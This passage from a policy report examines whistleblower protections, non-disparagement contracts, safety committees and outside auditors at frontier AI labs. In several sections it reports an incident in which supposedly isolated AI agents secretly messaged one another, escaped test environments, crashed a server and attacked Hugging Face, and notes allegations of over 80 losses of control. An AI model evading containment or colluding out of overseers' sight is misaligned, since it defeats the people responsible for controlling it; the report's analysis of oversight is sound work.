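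Suppose OpenAI's executives learn about the wrong settings and decide to launch anyway. The company's framework leaves the choice of settings to them, and they describe the test honestly when they publish the results. They may be behaving recklessly, but they have broken neither SB 53 nor their own rules. If the engineer tells the Attorney General, her protection depends on details that have little to do with whether she is right:

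| Her job | Damage she reasonably fears from a cyberattack by the model | Other facts | SB 53's special protection | Section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests models for risk | $2 billion | No breach of law | Yes | No |
| Tests models for risk | $300 million | No breach of law | No | No |
| Builds products | $2 billion | No breach of law | No | No |
| Builds products | $2 billion | OpenAI breaks its own framework | No | Yes |

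The employee has the same evidence about the same model in the first and third rows. In the fourth, she gains protection only because the company broke a promise. Staff therefore have less they can safely report if their lab promises less.

Section 1102.5 also might not cover a report made before the violation happens. If the executives publish the bad result as though it were sound, they will probably break the rule against false statements, because after her warning they can hardly claim to have acted in good faith. But they won't break it until they publish, which may be on launch day, nine days after she would be reporting it.

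Sayidali and colleagues also note that, before the Hugging Face break-in, an employee who warned the government that an OpenAI model might escape its test environment could not have been sure of protection. Federal law protects government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger", but private-sector staff are usually protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most states protect only reports of illegal conduct. New York is an exception, so a researcher in a lab's New York office may be safer than a colleague in San Francisco who reports the same thing.

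### Europe and Britain

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. The AI Act added itself to the list from August 2026. Britain had left the EU before the Directive's deadline and relies on its own Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998. The three systems differ at every test:

| Test | California, SB 53 | EU Directive | Britain |
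|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents | Nearly anyone with a work connection, including contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders | Employees, agency workers and some contractors |
| Belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable grounds to think the information true | Reasonable belief, including that the report is in the public interest |
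| Danger or wrongdoing | Catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | A breach of the AI Act or other listed EU law | A crime, breach of a legal duty, danger to anyone's health or safety, environmental damage, miscarriage of justice, or a cover-up of any of these |
| Recipient | Attorney General, federal authority, superior, or covered colleague who can act | Employer or public authority; the public in limited cases | Employer or a listed regulator; others, including the press, on stricter conditions |
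| Proof of retaliation | Report was a contributing factor; employer must then prove other reasons | Employer must justify the harm once the reporter shows a report and a harm | For a dismissal, the report must be the main reason |
| Remedy | Quick court orders and legal fees, plus remedies in other laws | Interim relief and full compensation under national law | Compensation without a cap; sometimes an interim order that keeps the contract going |

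The EU Directive, like California's section 1102.5, protects only reports of legal breaches, but it leaves a smaller gap. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as a major cyberattack. If OpenAI knowingly relied on a bad hacking test for a model it sold in Europe, it could be breaching that duty even where no California law applied. The Directive also treats conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach.

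The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and the office can send them questions through it. The Directive treats reports to EU bodies as reports to an authority. However, the tool opened more than eight months before the Directive applied to the AI Act, so staff who reported a breach of the Act before then could not be sure of protection.

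Legal protection depends more on an employee's location than on the quality of the reporting tool. According to Kodama and Chen, the Directive protects employees whose contracts fall under EU law, which helps a researcher in Paris but not most staff at American labs. An engineer in San Francisco could still send a report to Brussels, but SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators as protected recipients.

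She would have a promise from her employer, though. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a detailed guide to complying with the AI Act. Meta has not signed. Signatories commit not to retaliate against any person who gives the authorities information about systemic risks on reasonable grounds. The commitment applies even if no law has been broken, and it isn't confined to people in Europe. The AI Office can take a broken promise into account when it enforces the Act, but the engineer probably couldn't sue over it herself.

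British law comes closest to protecting reports of dangerous but lawful conduct. A researcher at DeepMind's London office can be protected for reporting that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if nobody is breaking the law, and there is no threshold of 50 victims. A purely financial disaster is harder to fit under this rule. The researcher would also struggle to find the right official, because Britain has no general AI regulator and each body on the government's list of recipients deals only with matters in its own field.

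Both European systems sometimes protect people who go to the press. Under the Directive, a whistleblower can go public if the authorities take no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She can go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, and an approaching launch might qualify. British law protects her only if going public is reasonable in the circumstances and not for personal gain. She must normally have already raised the matter, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence, but the law relaxes this requirement for exceptionally serious failures.

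### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would give the engineer much of the protection that California law lacks. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. It would protect them when they report a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a violation of federal law connected with AI. It would also protect reports of a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

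That last category would protect her in all four rows of the table above if she reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific. Sayidali and colleagues point out that this standard has been part of federal law for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. A report of a test with identifiable wrong settings is specific, but Jacob Coxon's complaint that the whole industry is moving too fast probably is not.

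Under this wording, the engineer would be reporting the company's poor response as well as the danger. If she went to the government on the day she found the mistake, before OpenAI had a chance to rerun the test, the company could argue that it hadn't failed to respond.

An employee could take her evidence to a supervisor, a regulator, law enforcement or any member of Congress, but the bill would not protect her for going to the press. It would forbid dismissal, demotion, threats, blacklisting, harassment and any other discrimination against her, even after she leaves. If she won a retaliation claim, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. Her employer could not use a contract to remove these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

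Under the federal AI whistleblower bill, a whistleblower would first have to complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to court only if the department reached no final decision within 180 days. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as giving people six years to file a claim, but that limit applies to the court action. The complaint to the department would follow the procedure in an aviation whistleblower law, which sets a 90-day deadline. Unless Congress changes this, an engineer who waited a year before calling a lawyer could be too late.

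Employers have some reason to worry about the bill's breadth. It defines AI to include software that learns from data, and its definition of an employer covers almost any business that pays for work. A shop that dismissed a programmer for poor performance might have to prove that his complaint about its stock-ordering system had nothing to do with the dismissal. The labs' objection about trade secrets is weaker, since a confidential report to a regulator threatens those secrets much less than a leak does. Congress could address the concern about breadth by limiting the bill to developers of the most powerful models, without copying SB 53's restriction to risk staff.

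Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans. It went to the Senate's health and labour committee, whose chairman received a letter of support from 22 organisations, according to Grassley's office (*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but the original bill already covered them.

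In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. It did not pass, and Legal 500 still described it as pending on 5 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the November elections. At the start of December, lawmakers were pressing for the defence bill to include controls on chip exports.

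If the whistleblower protections aren't added to the defence bill or passed by the Senate before this Congress ends in early January, they will lapse and their supporters will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. Grassley will no longer chair a committee once the Democrats take over the Senate, but the whistleblower bill has had Democratic sponsors from the beginning, so its chances may not be any worse.

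### Contracts that keep staff quiet

An employee who meets every test for legal protection may still stay silent because of a contract she has signed. A confidentiality agreement covers only company information, but a non-disparagement clause applies even to criticism that is true and reveals no secrets. Some contracts also require her to keep the agreement itself secret.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a lifelong non-disparagement clause. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and Sayidali and colleagues estimate that this put nearly $2 million at stake. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox that month. Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the threat to equity, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents containing the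 threat, some with his signature.

Press coverage led OpenAI, in about a week, to remove the clause from its standard exit papers and tell most former employees that it would not enforce it. The law might not have forced OpenAI to do either. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to give up rewards for reporting to the government and to tell the company before they spoke to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures.

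DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism, which Sofia Liguori publicised, may have less legal force than it appears to. British law voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, so DeepMind could not use the clause to punish her for telling a suitable regulator that a model was likely to endanger people. But her dispute with the company was mainly about military contracts and how staff should fight them, and an opinion on those subjects isn't a protected disclosure.

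American law leaves a similar gap. SB 53 bans contracts that prevent a covered employee from reporting to the listed recipients, and the federal bill would stop employers from using contracts to waive its protections. Neither would cancel a clause that forbids an employee to criticise the company in a newspaper. If Congress had passed Grassley's bill before 2024, Kokotajlo could have taken evidence of a specific danger to a regulator without fear of losing his shares, but OpenAI could still have enforced such a clause against him if he had warned the public.

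Labs have a legitimate interest in confidentiality, because a careless disclosure could help someone steal a model or build a weapon. Non-disparagement clauses are much harder to defend on safety grounds. A former employee who says that a lab rushed its tests doesn't help an attacker, and a confidentiality agreement would already cover the technical details. The clauses also conceal how often staff disagree with their company, since outsiders can't tell people who left satisfied from people who have promised not to complain.

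### Who exposes fraud, and what rewards change

Nobody has yet measured the effect of whistleblower laws at AI labs, but there is good research on corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. Employees exposed 17 per cent, more than the media or industry regulators, who exposed 13 per cent each. Auditors exposed 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent, although detecting fraud is part of their job.

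In 82 per cent of the cases where the whistleblower's name was known, the employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing significant responsibilities as a result of speaking up. Most of these employees exposed illegal conduct, the kind of report American law protects best.

Money seems to make people more willing to risk reporting wrongdoing. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and usually keeps 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. This reward is often available in health care because the government pays for much of it. Dyck and his coauthors found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 per cent in other industries.

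Rewards can't explain all of that difference. Health care fraud often involves false bills that ordinary staff can see, whereas accounting fraud may be visible only to a few executives. The study also covers only frauds that came to light, so it can't measure how many employees kept quiet.

The later study *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) deals better with the first of these problems. It uses appeals court rulings that increased the financial incentive to sue under the False Claims Act. People filed more lawsuits where the incentive rose. The government also investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the suits, and a larger share ended in settlements. If the extra money had mainly attracted weak claims, those shares should have fallen. A settlement doesn't prove fraud, since companies sometimes pay to end a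 case, but the result is good evidence against the common objection that rewards mostly produce weak claims.

Neither study shows that rewards would help with an AI model that is dangerous but lawful. Fraud investigators can check a bill against the work someone did, and the money they recover pays for the reward. If the engineer's report prevented a disaster, there would be no money to recover and no proof that the disaster would have happened. Rewards could also tempt staff to wait until a small problem had become an expensive one.

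The federal bill offers no reward. Legal 500 points out that lab staff might still use the False Claims Act if their company defrauded the government, for example by lying about a model's safety to win a federal contract. Otherwise the engineer's best outcome is to get back what she lost and some extra pay. On a salary of $300,000, eighteen months out of work would bring her $900,000 in double back pay. The bill doesn't mention shares, which are often worth more to lab staff than their salaries, so she would have to persuade a court to include them.

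California could add a reward to SB 53, but it would be small by the industry's standards. Thirty per cent of the maximum penalty would be $300,000 per violation, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo stood to lose.

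## Safety committees and who sits on them

Whistleblower law may protect the engineer who found the wrong test settings, but only someone with power over the launch can postpone it, and that person has to hear from her in time. Several labs have given part of this job to a safety committee, a standing group that reviews safety questions and either advises on decisions or makes them.

A safety committee's value depends on small details of how it is set up. If the chief executive can remove its members, they will hesitate to block his product. If managers choose what the committee reads, it will hear about an incorrect setting only when a manager thinks it matters. If managers have to consult the committee only before a release, it may never learn of a dangerous training run. If it can only give advice, management can ignore it. If nobody records who disagreed and why, investigators can't establish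 after an accident whether anyone foresaw it.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI set up its safety committee in May 2024, the members were chief executive Sam Altman, three other directors and five senior employees, including the heads of security and alignment science. Four months later the company turned it into an independent committee of directors, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were the head of Quora, a retired general and a former Sony lawyer. Removing Altman and the employees made the committee more independent of the chief executive, but it lost the people who best understood the tests.

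The committee belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company that builds and sells the models. When OpenAI reorganised that company in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware demanded conditions in return for not opposing the plan. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the main ones:

- The committee has an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, under a contract between the nonprofit and the company.
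- It can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings, and must receive whatever the company's board receives on safety.
- On safety questions, members may consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and not what shareholders would earn.

This is close to a right of consent, though directors hold it, not staff. OpenAI must also give the California Attorney General advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court hears disputes under the agreement. It would therefore be harder for OpenAI to quietly abolish this committee than it was for American employers to abolish their voluntary councils in the 1920s.

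The members are less independent than these rules suggest. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the reorganisation, pointed out in September that every director of the nonprofit except Kolter was also a director of the company. The other committee members were therefore checking a company they also helped to run. The nonprofit would also lose money if a delay hurt the company's value. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put its stake in OpenAI at about 26 per cent, a holding then worth $130 billion. The rule about considering only the mission is meant to deal with such conflicts, but a director's motives are hard to prove, and a director who wants to approve a release can usually find a reason that fits the mission.

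Both states also wanted more separation between the two boards. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit had a year to find at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who were not also on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026 and seems to be the second such director. Christiano attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

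Christiano is an outsider who knows OpenAI unusually well, since he worked there from 2017 to 2021. He also showed that a member can criticise the company in public when he wrote, in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. One member with this background can ask better questions, but the other members can outvote him.

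### What the committee has done with its power

The committee has used its authority at least twice. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had formally requested two model delays, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. Lopatto and Field (2026) also reported the two formal requests in their trial coverage for The Verge. Not For Private Gain quotes the testimony and adds that Kolter described no pushback from the company. Not For Private Gain found no public details of when or why the committee acted, so outsiders can't tell whether it stopped something dangerous or only asked for time to finish paperwork.

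OpenAI's bigger delays are harder to credit to the committee. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the August slowdown to the company, which was following its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee may have influenced either decision, or management may have made both on its own.

The Hugging Face attack raises a harder question about when the committee gets involved. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff noticed in May that supposedly isolated agents (AI models working through tasks on their own) were exchanging messages. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that they did not need to stop it. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later, and the attack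 followed within a week.

None of these was a decision about a release. The committee has overseen the development of models as well as their release since 2024. But the briefings OpenAI promised it that year were about major releases, and the California memorandum doesn't specify which events during development managers must report to it. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident.

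OpenAI has remained vague about this. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November, says that decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that advises management, and that the committee has oversight. That wording doesn't specify whether restarting a suspicious evaluation requires anyone's approval.

Even a committee with a clear right to be consulted needs people to read the evidence. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, but they work for the company rather than the committee. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that they have staff of their own. The members therefore depend heavily on what managers send them.

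OpenAI's earlier oversight bodies had the same weakness. Former directors and an employee testified at the Musk trial that they had raised concerns about safety processes, Courthouse News reported. Helen Toner, one of those directors, has said that the board learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from Twitter. A joint OpenAI-Microsoft Deployment Safety Board was supposed to approve major releases, but Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without that approval. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it.

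Staff can write to the committee, but the published rules give them no right to put anything on its agenda. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, addressed their protest to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another internal council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking to the press and argued that the dismissals had left colleagues afraid to raise problems and unsure what the rules were. Balesni had been discussing his work with directors and top executives, according to the letter, which gives only the researchers' side. If so, some employees could reach the board informally, but the engineer with nine days left may not have known any directors.

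On 16 November California sued the company and the foundation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper oversight and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. If the case goes ahead, the state could use it to find out what the committee knew before the attack.

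### Anthropic's trust and Google DeepMind's councils

Anthropic divides oversight between a trust and an executive. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Under the original plan, the number of directors it elects would grow in stages to a majority of the board. Anthropic chose the first five trustees, who could have no financial stake in the company, and trustees choose their successors. Christiano was one of the original five but left in 2024 to work for the US government.

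The trust can change who runs Anthropic but has no direct power over a model. If it thought a launch was reckless, it would have to persuade the directors to intervene or replace them with others who would. That might work against a chief executive who had ignored safety for a year, but it would probably take longer than nine days. The trust's best-known decisions are its appointments to the board, such as Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. These show that the trust functions, but not that it has ever made the company delay anything.

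The AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman questioned in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) whether the trust had even this much power. Anthropic had disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it hadn't published the exact threshold. Anthropic defended the override as a safeguard in case an experimental arrangement went wrong. That precaution is sensible for a new kind of institution, but Anthropic can't expect outsiders to rely on the trust while the threshold is secret, because a few big investors might be able to overrule it.

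The Responsible Scaling Officer holds day-to-day authority and also receives complaints about breaches of Anthropic's safety policy. Under the October 2024 version of that policy, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. If they decided to proceed, they had to send the board and the trust their decision, the supporting report and the internal feedback they had collected. This is a useful way to record dissent, because an employee who objected in writing could expect people outside management to see the objection before the launch, although the trust had no right to block it. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

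Google DeepMind's published documents name two internal bodies. The Responsibility and Safety Council, which senior executives have chaired, reviews projects against Google's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, under co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from very capable systems. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, DeepMind said that bodies like these would review and approve its plan when a model reached a warning threshold. The framework reserves no places for elected staff or outsiders and doesn't explain what happens if a council refuses to approve a plan.

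Google has tried outside members before. In 2016 DeepMind appointed independent reviewers for its health business, who could look into its work and publish what they found. They criticised the company publicly, but lost their role after Google took over the business in 2018. In March 2019 Google announced an outside council on AI ethics, and more than 2,000 employees protested against one of its members, the president of a conservative think tank. Staff had no formal say in who sat on the council, but their protest led Google to dissolve the whole council nine days after announcing it.

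### The White House accord and the European code

The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* says they promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since presented its agreements with outside evaluators as part of its commitments under the accord.

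The accord's promise of a board committee may change little at OpenAI, whose nonprofit board already has one. It could matter more at companies without one, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Staff are also unlikely to gain votes on these committees. Delaware law, which governs many American companies, allows only directors to be members of a board committee, so an engineer could attend as an adviser or observer but not vote. A committee's independence will also depend on who controls the company. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the voting power at Meta and could replace any director who obstructed him.

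The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is more precise about who should do what. It divides responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs:

| Job | Who normally does it | What the job involves |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory board, or another independent body | Checking how the company manages risk |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products | Managing the risks their own work creates |
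| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run research or products | Helping the owners of a risk and watching how they handle it |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate | Telling the overseers whether the system works |

A signatory that follows the code's model arrangement is presumed to comply, but it may organise itself differently if it can show the result is adequate. The monitoring rule is the most demanding. When Jared Kaplan was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, he was also its chief science officer, so he was close to the research whose risks he judged. Under the model arrangement, different people would hold those jobs.

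Kodama and Chen explain that signatories must also give their risk staff adequate resources and enough independence to estimate risks honestly, and must let people challenge decisions openly. As evidence of a healthy culture, the code accepts anonymous surveys in which staff report that they feel able to raise concerns. These provisions let employees challenge decisions but don't give them a seat on the overseeing body that makes them.

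### Joint committees in ordinary workplaces

Staff have seats on safety committees in many factories, hospitals and offices. In Britain, rules made in 1977 let a recognised union appoint safety representatives from among the employees. If at least two representatives ask in writing for a safety committee, the employer must consult them and set one up within three months. Separate rules from 1996 give much weaker rights to staff who have no union safety representative.

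| | Union representatives, 1977 rules | Other staff, 1996 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks for staff | People the union appoints | Elected representatives, or nobody if the employer consults staff directly |
| Inspecting the workplace | Normally every three months, and after serious accidents | No right |
| Investigating hazards and accidents | Yes | No right, but representatives can raise hazards with the employer |
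| Documents | Those that safety law requires the employer to keep | What they need for consultation, including accident records |
| Paid time for the role and training | Yes | Yes, for elected representatives |
| Demanding a committee | Yes, if two representatives ask | No right |

Google DeepMind recognises no union in London, so its staff there fall under the weaker rules. If the Communication Workers Union and Unite win recognition, they can appoint safety representatives, and two of those representatives could demand a safety committee. The committee would still cover risks to people at work, not to the public, and it would have no veto, because British law leaves the final decision with the employer.

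Ontario has given its joint committees somewhat stronger powers. Since 1979, most workplaces there with 20 or more employees have needed a committee. At least half its members must be workers without managerial duties, chosen by their colleagues or their union. An employer who receives a written recommendation must reply in writing within 21 days and explain any refusal. If the committee can't agree on a recommendation, either the management co-chair or the worker co-chair can send one alone. Specially trained members can stop dangerous work, but normally only if one from management and one from the workers agree.

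An AI lab could copy most of this without giving staff a veto. The engineer's representative could raise the faulty test in writing even if every manager on the committee disagreed, and management would have to answer with reasons. The deadline for that answer would have to be much shorter than 21 days.

### Do these committees prevent injuries?

The most frequently cited British evidence is *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (1995), by Barry Reilly, Pierella Paci and Peter Holl. It uses a 1990 national survey of workplaces to compare injury rates in manufacturing under different safety arrangements, allowing for other differences between the establishments. Workplaces where unions appointed all the employee members of a joint safety committee had, on average, 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 employees than those where management made safety decisions alone. The TUC describes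 that as half the injury rate.

The figure is large but comes from a single survey, so it can't show what would happen if a dangerous plant set up a committee. As with the hotline figures, good management may explain part of the difference. The bias can also run the other way, since workers in dangerous plants have more reason to join a union. *Workplace Risk, Establishment Size and Union Density* (Paul Fenn and Simon Ashby, 2004) used the 1998 round of the survey and found more reported injuries and illnesses where a larger share of staff belonged to a union.

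A change in the law allows a better comparison because it makes many employers create committees they had not chosen. In *The Effectiveness of Bill 70 and Joint Health and Safety Committees in Reducing Injuries in the Workplace* (1996), Wayne Lewchuk, Leslie Robb and Vivienne Walters compared lost-time accidents in Ontario before and after committees became compulsory. These accidents fell significantly at workplaces where managers and workers already had some sympathy for running safety jointly. The law had less effect where that sympathy was missing. Much of the benefit therefore seems to depend on attitudes that a legislature can't impose.

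In *Are Mandated Health and Safety Committees Substitutes for or Supplements to Labor Unions?* (1999), David Weil examined whether a committee can replace a union. Oregon had made committees compulsory at most workplaces in 1991, despite federal limits on employer-run staff bodies. Weil measured how actively inspectors enforced safety law, but did not measure injuries. Enforcement was already stronger at unionized workplaces, and the gap widened after the new law. If committees were a substitute for unions, the gap should have narrowed.

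These studies suggest that a committee mainly helps people who already have some power or goodwill behind them. A union can train its representatives, tell them about hazards at other plants, defend them if a manager retaliates, and call an inspector. Without that support, a representative on an identical committee may say nothing. The evidence doesn't show that committees are useless without unions, because Ontario's results also depended on management's attitude and Weil measured enforcement. But it gives little reason to expect much from a lab committee whose staff members depend on management for their jobs and have nobody outside to call.

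Unions can also affect how many injuries get reported. In *Coal Mine Safety: Do Unions Make a Difference?* (2013), Alison Morantz found that unionised American coal mines had 14 to 32 per cent fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 per cent fewer deaths than comparable mines without a union. But the unionised mines reported more minor injuries. The most likely explanation is that miners in a union feel safer reporting a sprained back, while deaths are hard to hide in any mine. Fenn and Ashby's result may partly reflect the same difference in reporting.

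### Why AI catastrophes are harder to count

Researchers can argue about injury figures because injuries are common enough to reveal differences between workplaces. Suppose workplaces without a union committee have 11 injuries a year per 1,000 employees and those with one have 5. With 50,000 employees in each group, researchers would expect about 550 injuries a year in the first group and 250 in the second, a gap far too large to be chance.

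Now suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI lab has a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year, and that a good safety committee cuts this to 2.5 per cent. Six labs running for ten years make 60 lab-years. The chance of seeing at most one catastrophe in that time would be:

- without good committees: 0.95⁶⁰ + 60 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵⁹, or about 19 per cent;
- with good committees everywhere: 0.975⁶⁰ + 60 × 0.025 × 0.975⁵⁹, or about 56 per cent.

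A decade with one catastrophe or none would therefore be weak evidence that the committees worked. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a study would need about 900 lab-years with good committees and another 900 without. With three labs in each group, that would take 300 years. The labs would also have to stay much the same throughout, and the first catastrophe might end the study early.

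Workplace safety committees also have an easier job than AI lab committees. Their members can readily check whether a machine has a guard, and they may be injured themselves if they ignore a missing one. Experts can disagree for months about whether an AI model is dangerous, and most of the people it puts at risk have never heard of the lab's committee.

Near misses are more common than catastrophes and so easier to study. OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control would be enough to look for patterns. But a lab that monitors its agents carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't, just as unionised mines report more sprained backs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) proposes that labs publish summaries of how they monitor the models they use internally and how they respond to worrying behaviour, and give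 sensitive details to regulators in confidence. A lab could add the number of days between staff first noticing a problem and the safety committee hearing about it. At OpenAI, about two months passed between staff noticing the agents' messages and the attack on Hugging Face.

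## Outside auditors and their contact with staff

Directors on a safety committee can check what managers tell them by bringing in an outsider. The engineer who found the wrong test settings might also prefer to talk to an outsider, who has no launch to protect and no power over her career. Labs have worked with external evaluators for several years, but the labs mostly decide whether staff may talk to the evaluators.

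### Testing, checking and investigating

Outsiders test AI labs' models, check the labs' safety claims and practices, and investigate incidents. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has done some of each. It takes no payment from labs for this work, according to METR's *Featured Research*, though the labs give it access and free use of their models.

Testing needs the least contact with staff. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. OpenAI gave METR the finished model and a version without the usual safeguards, shared the model's written reasoning, and answered a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

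OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one reason for outside testing. A tester who repeated the engineer's hacking test with the right settings could expose the mistake without having heard of her. But if the tester measured something else, they would miss it, and nobody outside the company would know to look for it.

Checking a company's claims depends more on its staff. METR has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. To review a 2025 pilot report, METR received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that the part of a later report about the risk of AI automating AI research did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small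 and too crudely worded to reveal much about the overall risk.

METR could publish an unwelcome finding, but Anthropic controlled much of the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report drew substantially on internal tests and monitoring that the public can't see. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

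A strict audit would compare what a lab did with a written requirement. An auditor might ask whether OpenAI's hacking test followed its Preparedness Framework, and would need access to the test records and probably to the people who ran the test. METR's reviews are closer to checking an argument. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, excludes regulatory compliance from the scope of its report on outside assessment.

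| | Testing a model | Checking safety claims | Investigating an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | METR and Redwood Research's review of the Hugging Face attack |
| Who chooses the outsider | The lab | The lab | The lab |
| Who pays | METR takes no fee | METR takes no fee | METR takes no fee, but used about $400,000 of free model access |
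| What the outsider sees | The model, its reasoning and written answers | The report and some internal evidence | Agents' messages and records of their work |
| Contact with staff | Little needed | Interviews with key employees | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Who controls publication | OpenAI approves the text | METR reaches its own verdict, but Anthropic decides which internal evidence becomes public | METR writes the report, but OpenAI can remove non-public information |

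In these examples, either the outsider asked for the conversations or the lab arranged them. That works when the outsider already knows whom to ask. An engineer who notices a problem that nobody else has seen needs to be able to start the conversation herself, preferably without her manager finding out.

### What METR and Redwood could see at OpenAI

The review of the Hugging Face attack gave outsiders unusually deep access to a serious incident. OpenAI agreed on 29 July to admit two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

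The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which are step-by-step records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit it used a simpler and broader search, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators also received 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used to communicate.

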